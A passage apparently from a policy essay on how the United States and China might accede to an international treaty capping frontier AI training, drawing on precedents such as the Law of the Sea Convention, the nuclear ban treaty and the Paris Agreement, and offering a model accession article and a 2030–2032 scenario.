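- In July 2019 the United States notified the UN that it did not intend to become a party and had no obligations from its signature, as the South China Morning Post's *China condemns ‘bullying’ as it joins UN arms trade treaty* reports.
- In September 2019 China announced that it planned to join.
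- In June 2020 China's legislature approved the decision.
- On 6 July 2020 China deposited its instrument of accession, and it became the 107th party 90 days later, on 4 October, according to Control Arms' *China joins the ATT* (2020).

China used its accession to the arms trade treaty to contrast itself with the United States. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, presented the accession as support for multilateralism and criticised "bullying". Focus Malaysia's *China slams US as it joins global arms trade treaty at UN* took the remark as aimed at the Trump administration. Wu thought the legislature's vote showed that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power.

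The order of events suggests that the American rejection made joining more attractive to China. But Chinese officials may have been preparing the decision before 2019, and none of these reports describes their discussions with one another.

The treaty also required little of its parties. AFP's *China signs UN arms trade treaty* (2020) reports that China said it already allowed arms exports only to sovereign states. Each exporting government judges the risks of its own sales, and no inspector can overrule it. China was the world's fifth-largest arms exporter from 2014 to 2018, so its accession extended the treaty to a large share of the trade, at least formally. The final clauses helped modestly, because they allow any state that has not signed to accede once the treaty is in force. No party could have vetoed China's accession, whereas any party to the Council of Europe's AI convention could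 block China from joining that convention.

In this case, rivalry between the United States and China seems to have led one of them to join, though it is usually given as the reason neither will accept limits on AI. China might join an AI treaty that Washington had loudly rejected if joining meant sharing incident reports and helping to design tests. It would be less likely to accept a cap on training that bound China alone.

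### The Law of the Sea Convention

The United States secured changes in its favour to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) but still did not join. The convention covers navigation, fishing and coastal waters, among other things, and its Part XI covers mining on the deep seabed, which belongs to no country. Part XI limited production and required private miners to transfer technology to developing countries and to an international mining company called the Enterprise. The *Law of the Sea Forum*, a symposium on the later changes, recounts that President Reagan refused to sign the convention because of Part XI, and that most other industrialised countries signed but did not ratify it.

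The convention would take effect a year after any 60 states had ratified it. The 60th ratification came in November 1993, and nearly all the ratifying states were developing countries. A treaty on seabed mining was about to take effect without most of the countries that had the money and equipment to mine the seabed.

Informal talks had been under way since 1990, and with the date now fixed they ended in a deal. On 28 July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted a supplementary agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994). Its main changes were these:

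| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to transfer it | No compulsory transfer |
| Output | Production ceilings | No ceilings |
| Voting in the seabed council | No separate vote for groups of states | A majority in any of several groups of members can block a decision |
| American seat on the council | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed, if the United States joins |

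The agreement reserves a seat for the state that had the largest economy on the day the convention took effect. Because that date is fixed, the description can only ever fit the United States, which the agreement doesn't name in connection with the seat.

This was enough for most of the absent countries to join. Germany did so in October 1994; France, Japan and China in 1996; and Russia and Britain in 1997. Smaller states are still joining. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* records that Kyrgyzstan joined in September 2025 and Cambodia in February 2026.

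The Clinton administration signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention in October 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on either. Some opponents denied that the agreement had amended the convention. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* answers that under Article 2 the agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with Part XI, and that the seabed authority has treated even the earliest parties as bound by it. This legal argument is convincing, but it did not end the political dispute. Twelve years after the changes, Browne (2006), in *The Law of the Sea Convention and U.S. Policy*, still listed whether the convention was "really 'fixed'" among the issues for the Senate.

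The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held three hearings on the convention in 2011 and 2012 but took no action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention*. By July 2012, 34 senators had said they would vote against it, the minimum needed to block a treaty. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

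The 1994 agreement arguably rescued the convention, since nearly every industrial power except the United States joined. But its changes did not depend on American ratification, so developing countries gave up the technology transfer and production limits without getting the United States to join, even though its objections had started the renegotiation. The old rules would not return if the United States stayed out, so senators had little to lose by waiting.

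The United States did join one part of the system, a 1995 agreement on fish stocks that cross between national waters and the high seas. It builds on the convention, but a state can join it without joining the convention. The Senate approved the agreement in 1996, and the United States ratified it that August.

### What a database of 128 agreements adds

Single cases can mislead, so evidence from many treaties is useful. The study of the ratification gap by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, introduced at the beginning, drew on a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The database covers 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). The study found no significant link between the gap and any design feature it tested, and pointed to domestic politics instead.

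The Senate's treatment of the Law of the Sea Convention fits that conclusion well. The 1994 agreement met nearly every stated American objection, but enough senators to block ratification remained opposed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that delay is risky, because a new government may take office before ratification and not share the old one's reasons for signing. Clinton lost his easy majority for the Chemical Weapons Convention in much the same way, less than two years after the United States signed it.

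The null result, however, is only weak evidence against careful final clauses. The study did not test entry-into-force conditions, deadlines, trade rules for non-parties, reserved status or the terms of accession, which are the features that mattered in the cases above. It was also produced quickly, at a two-day event with about sixty participants. The gap they tried to explain is concentrated in a handful of agreements, so there was little variation to analyse.

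The measure covers only signatories. China and France acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having signed it, and China did the same with the Arms Trade Treaty, so none of these decisions would have changed the gap. The measure also gives every signatory the same weight. The Arms Trade Treaty has about 130 signatories, so American ratification, which would matter more than any other, would reduce its gap by less than one percentage point.

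Design and domestic politics are compatible explanations for why major powers later joined treaties. The countdown in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a design feature, worked by changing what a president and a Senate leader found urgent.

### Choosing other cases

The four cases here show that a major power can join a treaty it at first stayed out of, and they suggest some of the ways this can happen. They do not show how often it happens. Someone who studied the mine ban, the cluster munitions treaty and the Rome Statute instead would conclude that major powers do not join late. The mine ban has been in force for more than 27 years, and the United States, China and Russia are still outside it.

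In every case where the power joined, it had little left to give up. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, China and France kept their nuclear weapons, and China continued to assess its own arms sales. By contrast, a limit on frontier AI training would require the United States and China to stop something they still wanted to do, unless an accident or a change of government had already changed their minds.

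After the treaties came into force, France and China took 22 years to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China took more than five to join the Arms Trade Treaty. AI companies now release new leading models every few months. If either superpower took as long to accept limits on training, the systems those limits were meant to prevent might already exist.

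## Terms on which the United States and China could accede

France and China decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the early 1990s, on terms set in 1968. An AI treaty that starts without the United States and China should also have its accession terms ready in advance, because a government that is willing to join may hold office for only a few years. The accession article should specify what that government must do with the models and data centres it already has, whether it can wait for its rival to join, and how much say it will have over rules that others wrote.

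### Open accession or negotiated terms

A state joins the nuclear ban treaty by depositing an instrument of accession. Article 14 provides only that the treaty "shall be open for accession", so no party can object to a newcomer or ask it for anything extra. The World Trade Organization is much harder to join. Under Article XII of its founding agreement, a state joins on terms it negotiates with the members. A working party questions the applicant about its laws, and any member can bargain with it over tariffs and services. The members may approve the terms by a two-thirds vote, but in practice they wait for consensus.

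China applied to join the WTO's predecessor in July 1986 and joined the WTO in December 2001. It accepted terms that older members did not face, including eight years of yearly trade policy reviews and a special twelve-year rule that let other members restrict surges of Chinese goods. The members could demand these terms because China badly wanted secure access to their markets.

The founders of an AI treaty would have much less to offer either superpower. Negotiated entry would also let whichever superpower joined first block the other. If the United States joined first, it could set terms that no Chinese government would accept, or never agree to any. Open accession avoids this problem, but the Council of Europe's AI convention has it because any party can block China's invitation.

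If accession is open to any state, a state could join a treaty to weaken it from inside. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a good safeguard against this. Any member of the United Nations may accede, but a state that does so gets a vote only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica. China acceded in June 1983, built a research station, and gained its vote in October 1985. An AI treaty could likewise let any state join, and give it a seat on the council once it had opened its large data centres to inspection.

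### Disarm then join, or join then disarm

The nuclear ban forbids weapons that a nuclear-armed state already has. Article 4 gives such a state two ways to join, which Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* calls "destroy-and-join" and "join-and-destroy". The table follows the treaty text and the first meeting's decisions, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

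| Step | Disarm, then join | Join, then disarm |
|---|---|---|
| On joining | The weapons are already gone | Take all weapons out of operational status immediately |
| Plan | None | Submit one within 60 days, negotiate it with the verifying authority, then seek the members' approval |
| Destruction | The authority checks that the old programme has ended irreversibly | Finish within ten years, or up to fifteen with an extension |
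| Agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency | Start talks within 180 days of joining and finish within 18 months of joining | Start talks by the time destruction is complete and finish within 18 months of starting |

The treaty left the deadline for destroying weapons to the parties' first meeting, in 2022. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the parties chose ten years and allowed up to five more for "unexpected difficulties in the disarmament process". A state that wants more time has to explain the delay and submit a new plan, and the other parties decide whether to grant it. The decision does not specify whether the ten years start when the state joins or when the parties approve its plan. Countries that host another state's weapons have 90 days to remove them.

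A ten-year deadline is technically realistic. The United States dismantled about 1,400 warheads a year in the 1990s, according to Norwegian People's Aid, and at that rate one country could dismantle more than the world's 12,187 warheads in ten years. But in 2023 it dismantled only 69, a pace that would remove 690 in ten years.

Countries have given up nuclear weapons both before and after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined and admitted only in March 1993 that it had ever had any. Inspectors then had to reconstruct the finished programme from its records and leftover material. Ukraine joined in December 1994 with Soviet warheads still on its territory, so other governments could watch as it sent the remaining warheads to Russia over about the next eighteen months.

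Article 4 also requires the parties to designate an authority to negotiate each disarmament plan and check that the state carries it out. The first meeting decided it did not have to choose one yet and gave the subject to a working group. The group's chairs, Malaysia and New Zealand, later described its discussions as "incremental" in a report to a United Nations meeting. In March 2026 the parties were still exploring who should sit on the authority and how it would work with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The working group has reported that experts generally agree that inspectors could verify disarmament with existing tools and without seeing secret weapon designs. The Japanese disarmament campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, counts verification among the subjects on which the December Review Conference made progress.

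If a nuclear-armed state joined before the parties had designated an authority, the UN Secretary-General would have to call an extraordinary meeting. The new member's plan would be due within 60 days, so more than seventy governments would be choosing inspectors while the state waited to learn whom it had to negotiate with. No nuclear-armed state is close to joining, so the delay in designating an authority has done no harm so far. An AI treaty should name its inspectors at the start, because an accident could lead a superpower to join with little warning.

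### Models already trained and data centres already built

Under a cap on training, the nearest equivalent of a warhead is a model whose training exceeded the cap. A government could delete such models before it joined, but a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, fit on a few hard drives, so inspectors could not show that nobody had kept a copy. If a developer had already released the weights publicly, even an honest government could not get them back.

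Disarming before joining would work better for data centres, because inspectors can count chips and see whether an operator has taken a large cluster apart. But few governments would dismantle equipment worth tens of billions of dollars before their rival had promised anything, so joining first is the only order that either superpower is likely to consider.

The steps in Article 4 of the nuclear ban adapt fairly well to a cap on AI training. On the day the cap took effect, the state would stop all training above it, much as a nuclear-armed state takes its weapons out of operational status. It would give inspectors a list of its large data centres and biggest models, then agree with them on how to monitor each site. But the ban's ten-year deadline would be far too long. Most of the chips in the listed data centres would be obsolete by then, so the deadline should be a matter of months.

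The treaty should probably not require the United States or China to give up the models it already has. Hospitals and businesses would depend on them, inspectors could not confirm the deletion, and neither government would agree. The treaty could let each state keep its models if it guarded the weights against theft and did not train them further beyond the cap. This would preserve the lead of American and Chinese developers, and other countries could fairly complain, as India has about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the rules reward whoever moved first.

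The treaty would then need a cut-off date for the models a state may keep. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush to qualify. That would not work for AI, because a 2026 cut-off would require the United States to give up several generations of models if it joined in 2030. A cut-off tied to the date of accession would be more acceptable, although a government could then time its accession to suit its own developers.

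### Joining on the same day

On 3 September 2016, the day before a G20 summit in Hangzhou, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping handed the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, their countries' instruments for joining the Paris Agreement. China's legislature had approved ratification earlier that day. The two governments had been preparing since November 2014, when they announced their climate targets together in Beijing. In March 2016 they promised to sign the agreement on the first possible day and to join it within the year.

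Obama and Xi deposited their instruments for the Paris Agreement together, but only politics linked the two. Each instrument was legally complete on its own, so Obama's would still have bound the United States if Xi had changed his mind that morning. Neither leader risked much, because the agreement's targets were not binding. If only one country accepted a cap on AI training, it would lose much more.

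Joining the Paris Agreement together did not keep both the United States and China in it. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, while China stayed in throughout.

International organisations have also arranged for rivals to join as a pair. The UN General Assembly admitted East and West Germany by a single resolution in September 1973, and did the same for the two Koreas in 1991. The members of the WTO's predecessor agreed in 1992 to admit China before Taiwan. Ministers approved China's terms on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day.

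### Instruments that wait for each other

A treaty could go further and let the United States or China deposit an instrument of accession that takes effect only when the other deposits one too. Suppose a cap on both countries is worth 3 to each, and no cap is worth 0. If only one country is capped, it loses 5 and the other gains 5.

With ordinary instruments, each country does better by staying out, which brings a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if its rival has joined and 0 instead of −5 if it has not. If each instrument instead takes effect only once both countries have deposited one, a country that deposits gets 3 if its rival does too and 0 otherwise. A country that does not deposit gets 0 whatever its rival does, because the rival's instrument never takes effect. Depositing therefore never leaves a country worse off, and it leaves the country better off if its rival also deposits.

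The example assumes that both governments would prefer a cap on both countries to no cap, and that each would notice if the other cheated. If one of them expects to win the AI race, this arrangement gives it no reason to join.

Ukraine's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how such a condition can work. In November 1994 its parliament approved accession, but the decision would take effect only after the nuclear powers had signed a document giving Ukraine security guarantees. Russia, meanwhile, would not complete its ratification of START I, an arms reduction treaty with the United States, until Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No country had to act first, because the steps were completed together at a summit in Budapest on 5 December. The United States, Russia and Britain signed security assurances, Ukraine handed over its instrument of accession, and START I entered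 into force. But the condition ensured only that Russia would sign the assurances, not that it would keep them, and in 2014 Russia seized Crimea.

A legislature can set its own conditions for joining a treaty. In April 1997, opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted to stop President Clinton from depositing the American ratification until Russia, China and several other countries had ratified. Supporters objected that this would let foreign governments decide whether the United States could join, and the Senate removed the conditions. For a cap on AI training, many senators might see an advantage in making American membership depend on other countries' ratification.

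Each country's instrument of accession should take effect once the other country has deposited its own, even if that deposit is also conditional. If each instrument required the other to be in effect first, neither would ever take effect. The treaty also has to authorise conditional instruments expressly, because a depositary might otherwise refuse them. These instruments should expire after a few years unless renewed, so that a forgotten promise from one government does not suddenly bind a later one.

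### Seats and votes for latecomers

The drafters can reserve council seats for leading AI countries without naming them. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves places on its 35-member board for the ten members most advanced in atomic technology. China joined the agency in 1984, 27 years after it was founded, and has sat on the board under that rule. The International Labour Organization similarly reserves ten government seats for states "of chief industrial importance". The United States joined the labour body in 1934, although it had refused to join the closely linked League of Nations.

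Such a rule lets founders use the seats until larger countries join. The 1994 seabed agreement also promised the United States a seat, but no other country can ever use it.

Weighted votes are riskier. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mainly on a member's financial contribution. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of them, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block those decisions alone. Members agreed in 2010 to give China and other emerging economies more votes, but the reform did not take effect until January 2016 because Congress delayed approval.

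Weighted voting would be even more lopsided in a small treaty. Suppose that the founders have 20 per cent of world GDP and votes are proportional to GDP. The United States, with about 25 per cent, would have 25 ÷ 45, or 56 per cent, of the votes on the day it joined. If China followed with about 17 per cent, the two together would have 42 ÷ 62, or 68 per cent, enough to change any rule that needed a two-thirds majority. Weighting by AI compute would favour the United States even more. Giving each council member one vote is safer, with separate protection for the few decisions that matter most to the superpowers.

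### Reservations

A reservation is a statement a state makes when it joins a treaty to exclude or change the effect of part of the treaty for itself. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with its object and purpose. Article 16 of the nuclear ban treaty forbids all reservations.

An AI treaty should forbid reservations to its training limits, as the nuclear ban treaty does for its articles, because an exception for military models would greatly weaken the cap. But a legislature can still attach conditions under another name. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its articles, yet the US Senate attached its condition on samples.

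It helps if the treaty itself addresses the most likely demand, which is to protect sensitive information during inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment and put away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, provided it makes a reasonable effort to answer inspectors' concerns in other ways. A similar rule for data centres could let inspectors check chips and records of their use without copying a model's weights.

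For less important duties, the drafters could adopt the rule in the 1965 convention against racial discrimination that a reservation fails if two-thirds of the parties object. This would give members some control over a newcomer's reservations without letting any single rival block them.

### Amendments

The amendment rule matters to late members, who may want to change the treaty, and to founders, who may fear that a late member will undermine it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty protects every member from unwanted change by letting a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeat a proposal. If an AI treaty used this rule, any member, including the United States or China after joining, could block every later improvement.

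Article 10 of the nuclear ban treaty is more flexible. With 75 parties, a proposed amendment needs the support of 38 to get onto the agenda and 50 to pass. It takes effect once 38 have ratified it, but only for those that have ratified. No party can block a change for the others or be forced to accept one. The drawback is that members may end up with different rules. That would be a nuisance for incident reports, but it would make a training cap unworkable, since no country would accept a stricter limit than its rival's.

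The Montreal Protocol is a better model for numerical limits. Its members can tighten controls on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those who voted against the change. Since 1990, that vote has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members. An AI treaty could require a two-thirds vote to change its cap, including the votes of the United States and China once they had joined. Each country could then block a change but would need other members' support to make one.

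This would freeze the cap whenever the two governments disagreed. A frozen cap can also become weaker over time, because developers find ways to train better models with the same computing power. Still, a superpower is unlikely to let other countries tighten a cap on its largest companies without its consent, and a cap that changes slowly is better than one it rejects.

Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, a state that joins a treaty after an amendment is in force normally joins the amended version. A superpower that waited would therefore be joining under rules it had no part in making. An automatic review of those rules could make this easier to accept. The review should come after the state joins, so that the founders do not make concessions to a country that then stays out. In the 1994 seabed agreement, other countries made such concessions to the United States, which has still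 not joined.

### Should the committed states go first?

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that an organisation can reach deeper cooperation if it starts with the states that want it most and admits the others in sequence. If every state joins at the start, the least willing members keep the rules weak. If the most willing join first, they can set demanding rules that later arrivals are too few to undo.

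In an invented example, nine states want rules of different strictness, from 1 for the least willing to 9 for the most. They start with no rules, move one step at a time, and need a two-thirds majority for each step.

- **All nine start together.** Six votes can raise the level to 4, because the states that want 4 or more number exactly six. Only five want to go on to 5, so the rules stop at 4.
- **The three keenest start alone.** Two votes are enough, and they raise the level to 8. The states that want 6, 5 and 4 then join one after another. With six members, four votes can lower the level to 7, but there are not enough to lower it further.

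Even if the last three states joined, the rules would fall only to 6. The same nine states would have stricter rules than if they had all started together, because the two-thirds requirement now makes strict rules harder to loosen rather than harder to adopt.

The main objection is that a treaty written to suit the committed founders may exclude the country that matters most. In the example, suppose a state joins only if the rules are closer to what it wants than having no rules would be. The state that wants 3 would accept a level of 4 but refuse a level of 7, and that state could be the United States or China.

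Britain's experience in Europe suggests that a powerful latecomer may join and then try to change the rules. Britain declined to help found the European Economic Community in 1957, applied in 1961 and entered in 1973, after France had twice blocked it. By then the founders had agreed on farm subsidies that suited France much better than Britain. Britain renegotiated its terms within two years and in 1984 won a permanent reduction in its payments. The founders kept most of their rules but argued with Britain about money for a decade.

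The founders of an AI treaty would also differ from the keen states that Downs and his colleagues had in mind. European governments that wanted deep economic integration had to open their own markets first. A country with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing by voting for a severe cap on training, so its support is poor evidence of what a country with such developers could accept. It would also gain no experience of enforcing the cap that might reassure countries that join later.

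Slow accession is an even bigger problem. The European Community had six members in 1958, and its successor, the European Union, reached 28 in 2013. AI developers will not wait 55 years for a treaty to gain members, or even the 15 years that China spent negotiating to join the World Trade Organization.

Michael Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that adding less willing states need not weaken a treaty if members can accept different levels of obligation. This would avoid part of the dilemma. Staged obligations apply the same idea by letting the committed states start with demanding rules for incident reports and testing. The founders should keep the training cap simple and ask American and Chinese experts to comment on it even while both governments refuse to join.

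### A model accession article

The article below fits the three-part treaty described earlier. Part A covers shared reports and testing, Part B sets conditions on selling AI models, and Part C limits training, starting 180 days after both the United States and China have become parties.

> (1) Any state may accede by depositing an instrument, and the treaty binds it 90 days later. No party may object or demand further terms. (2) The United States or China may declare that its instrument takes effect only once the other has deposited one, even if the other's is also conditional. A conditional instrument lapses after three years unless renewed. (3) Within 60 days of being bound, an acceding state shall give the secretariat a list of its large data centres and of all models trained above the Part C limit. The secretariat shall check the list within another 90 days and keep the details confidential.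 (4) Once Part C applies, a party may keep a model above the limit only if the model's training ended before the later of the US and Chinese deposits. The party shall guard the model against theft and may not train it further. (5) Five of the council's eleven seats belong to the parties with the most AI compute. An acceding state may take one of these seats once the secretariat has checked its list. Each council member has one vote, and decisions need eight votes. (6) The parties shall hold a review conference within a year of the United States or China becoming bound. (7) Amendments need the approval of two-thirds of the parties. Amendments to Parts A and B bind only the parties that accept them. Amendments to Part C also need the consent of the United States and China, if they are parties, and then bind every party. (8) Parties may not make reservations, but during inspections they may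 cover equipment and papers unrelated to the treaty.

### The United States in 2030, China in 2032

In this example, twenty countries with 15 per cent of world GDP have brought the treaty into force. On 1 March 2030 a new American administration, with the Senate's approval, deposits an unconditional instrument of accession. The treaty binds the United States from 30 May. The United States submits its list by 29 July, and the secretariat finishes checking it by 27 October. The United States then takes a council seat, and the founder with the fifth-largest amount of compute loses its reserved seat. The United States cannot block a council decision alone, because that takes four of the eleven votes.

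American membership also raises the parties' share of world GDP from 15 to about 40 per cent. Part B requires 20 per cent, so the rules on selling AI models start on 26 November 2030. From then, American companies must submit test results to sell in any member's market, including their own, and Chinese companies must do the same to sell in the United States.

Part C has not started, and American developers can still train models of any size. By May 2031 the review conference has met. The United States asks for cheaper tests and gets some of what it wants, but any change, including one that would make China's entry harder, needs the votes of two-thirds of the parties.

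The United States could have made its instrument of accession conditional on China's. It would then have had no council seat for two years, no part in the review and no duty to show inspectors its data centres. The training cap would have taken effect on the same day either way. A conditional instrument is therefore most useful to a government that cares more about avoiding disclosure than about gaining influence.

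China deposits its instrument on 1 March 2032. It is bound on 30 May, submits its list by 29 July, and the secretariat finishes checking the list by 27 October. Part C starts for every party a month later, on 26 November. If the secretariat had 180 days for its check, the cap would start before anyone had confirmed where China's largest data centres were.

Neither country gains much by starting one last enormous training run in the spring of 2032, because once the cap took effect it would have to shut down any model over the cap that was finished after 1 March. But China chose that date, and it could have waited until its best developer had finished a run while an American company was still halfway through one. The two governments would probably have to agree on the date in advance, as they did before Hangzhou.

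The cap would also begin a little over three weeks after an American presidential election. If the winner had campaigned against the cap, China would be joining a limit that the United States might soon leave. Any party could suspend Part C on 30 days' notice if the United States or China left, so China would not have to remain capped alone for long, but this clause would not keep the cap in force.
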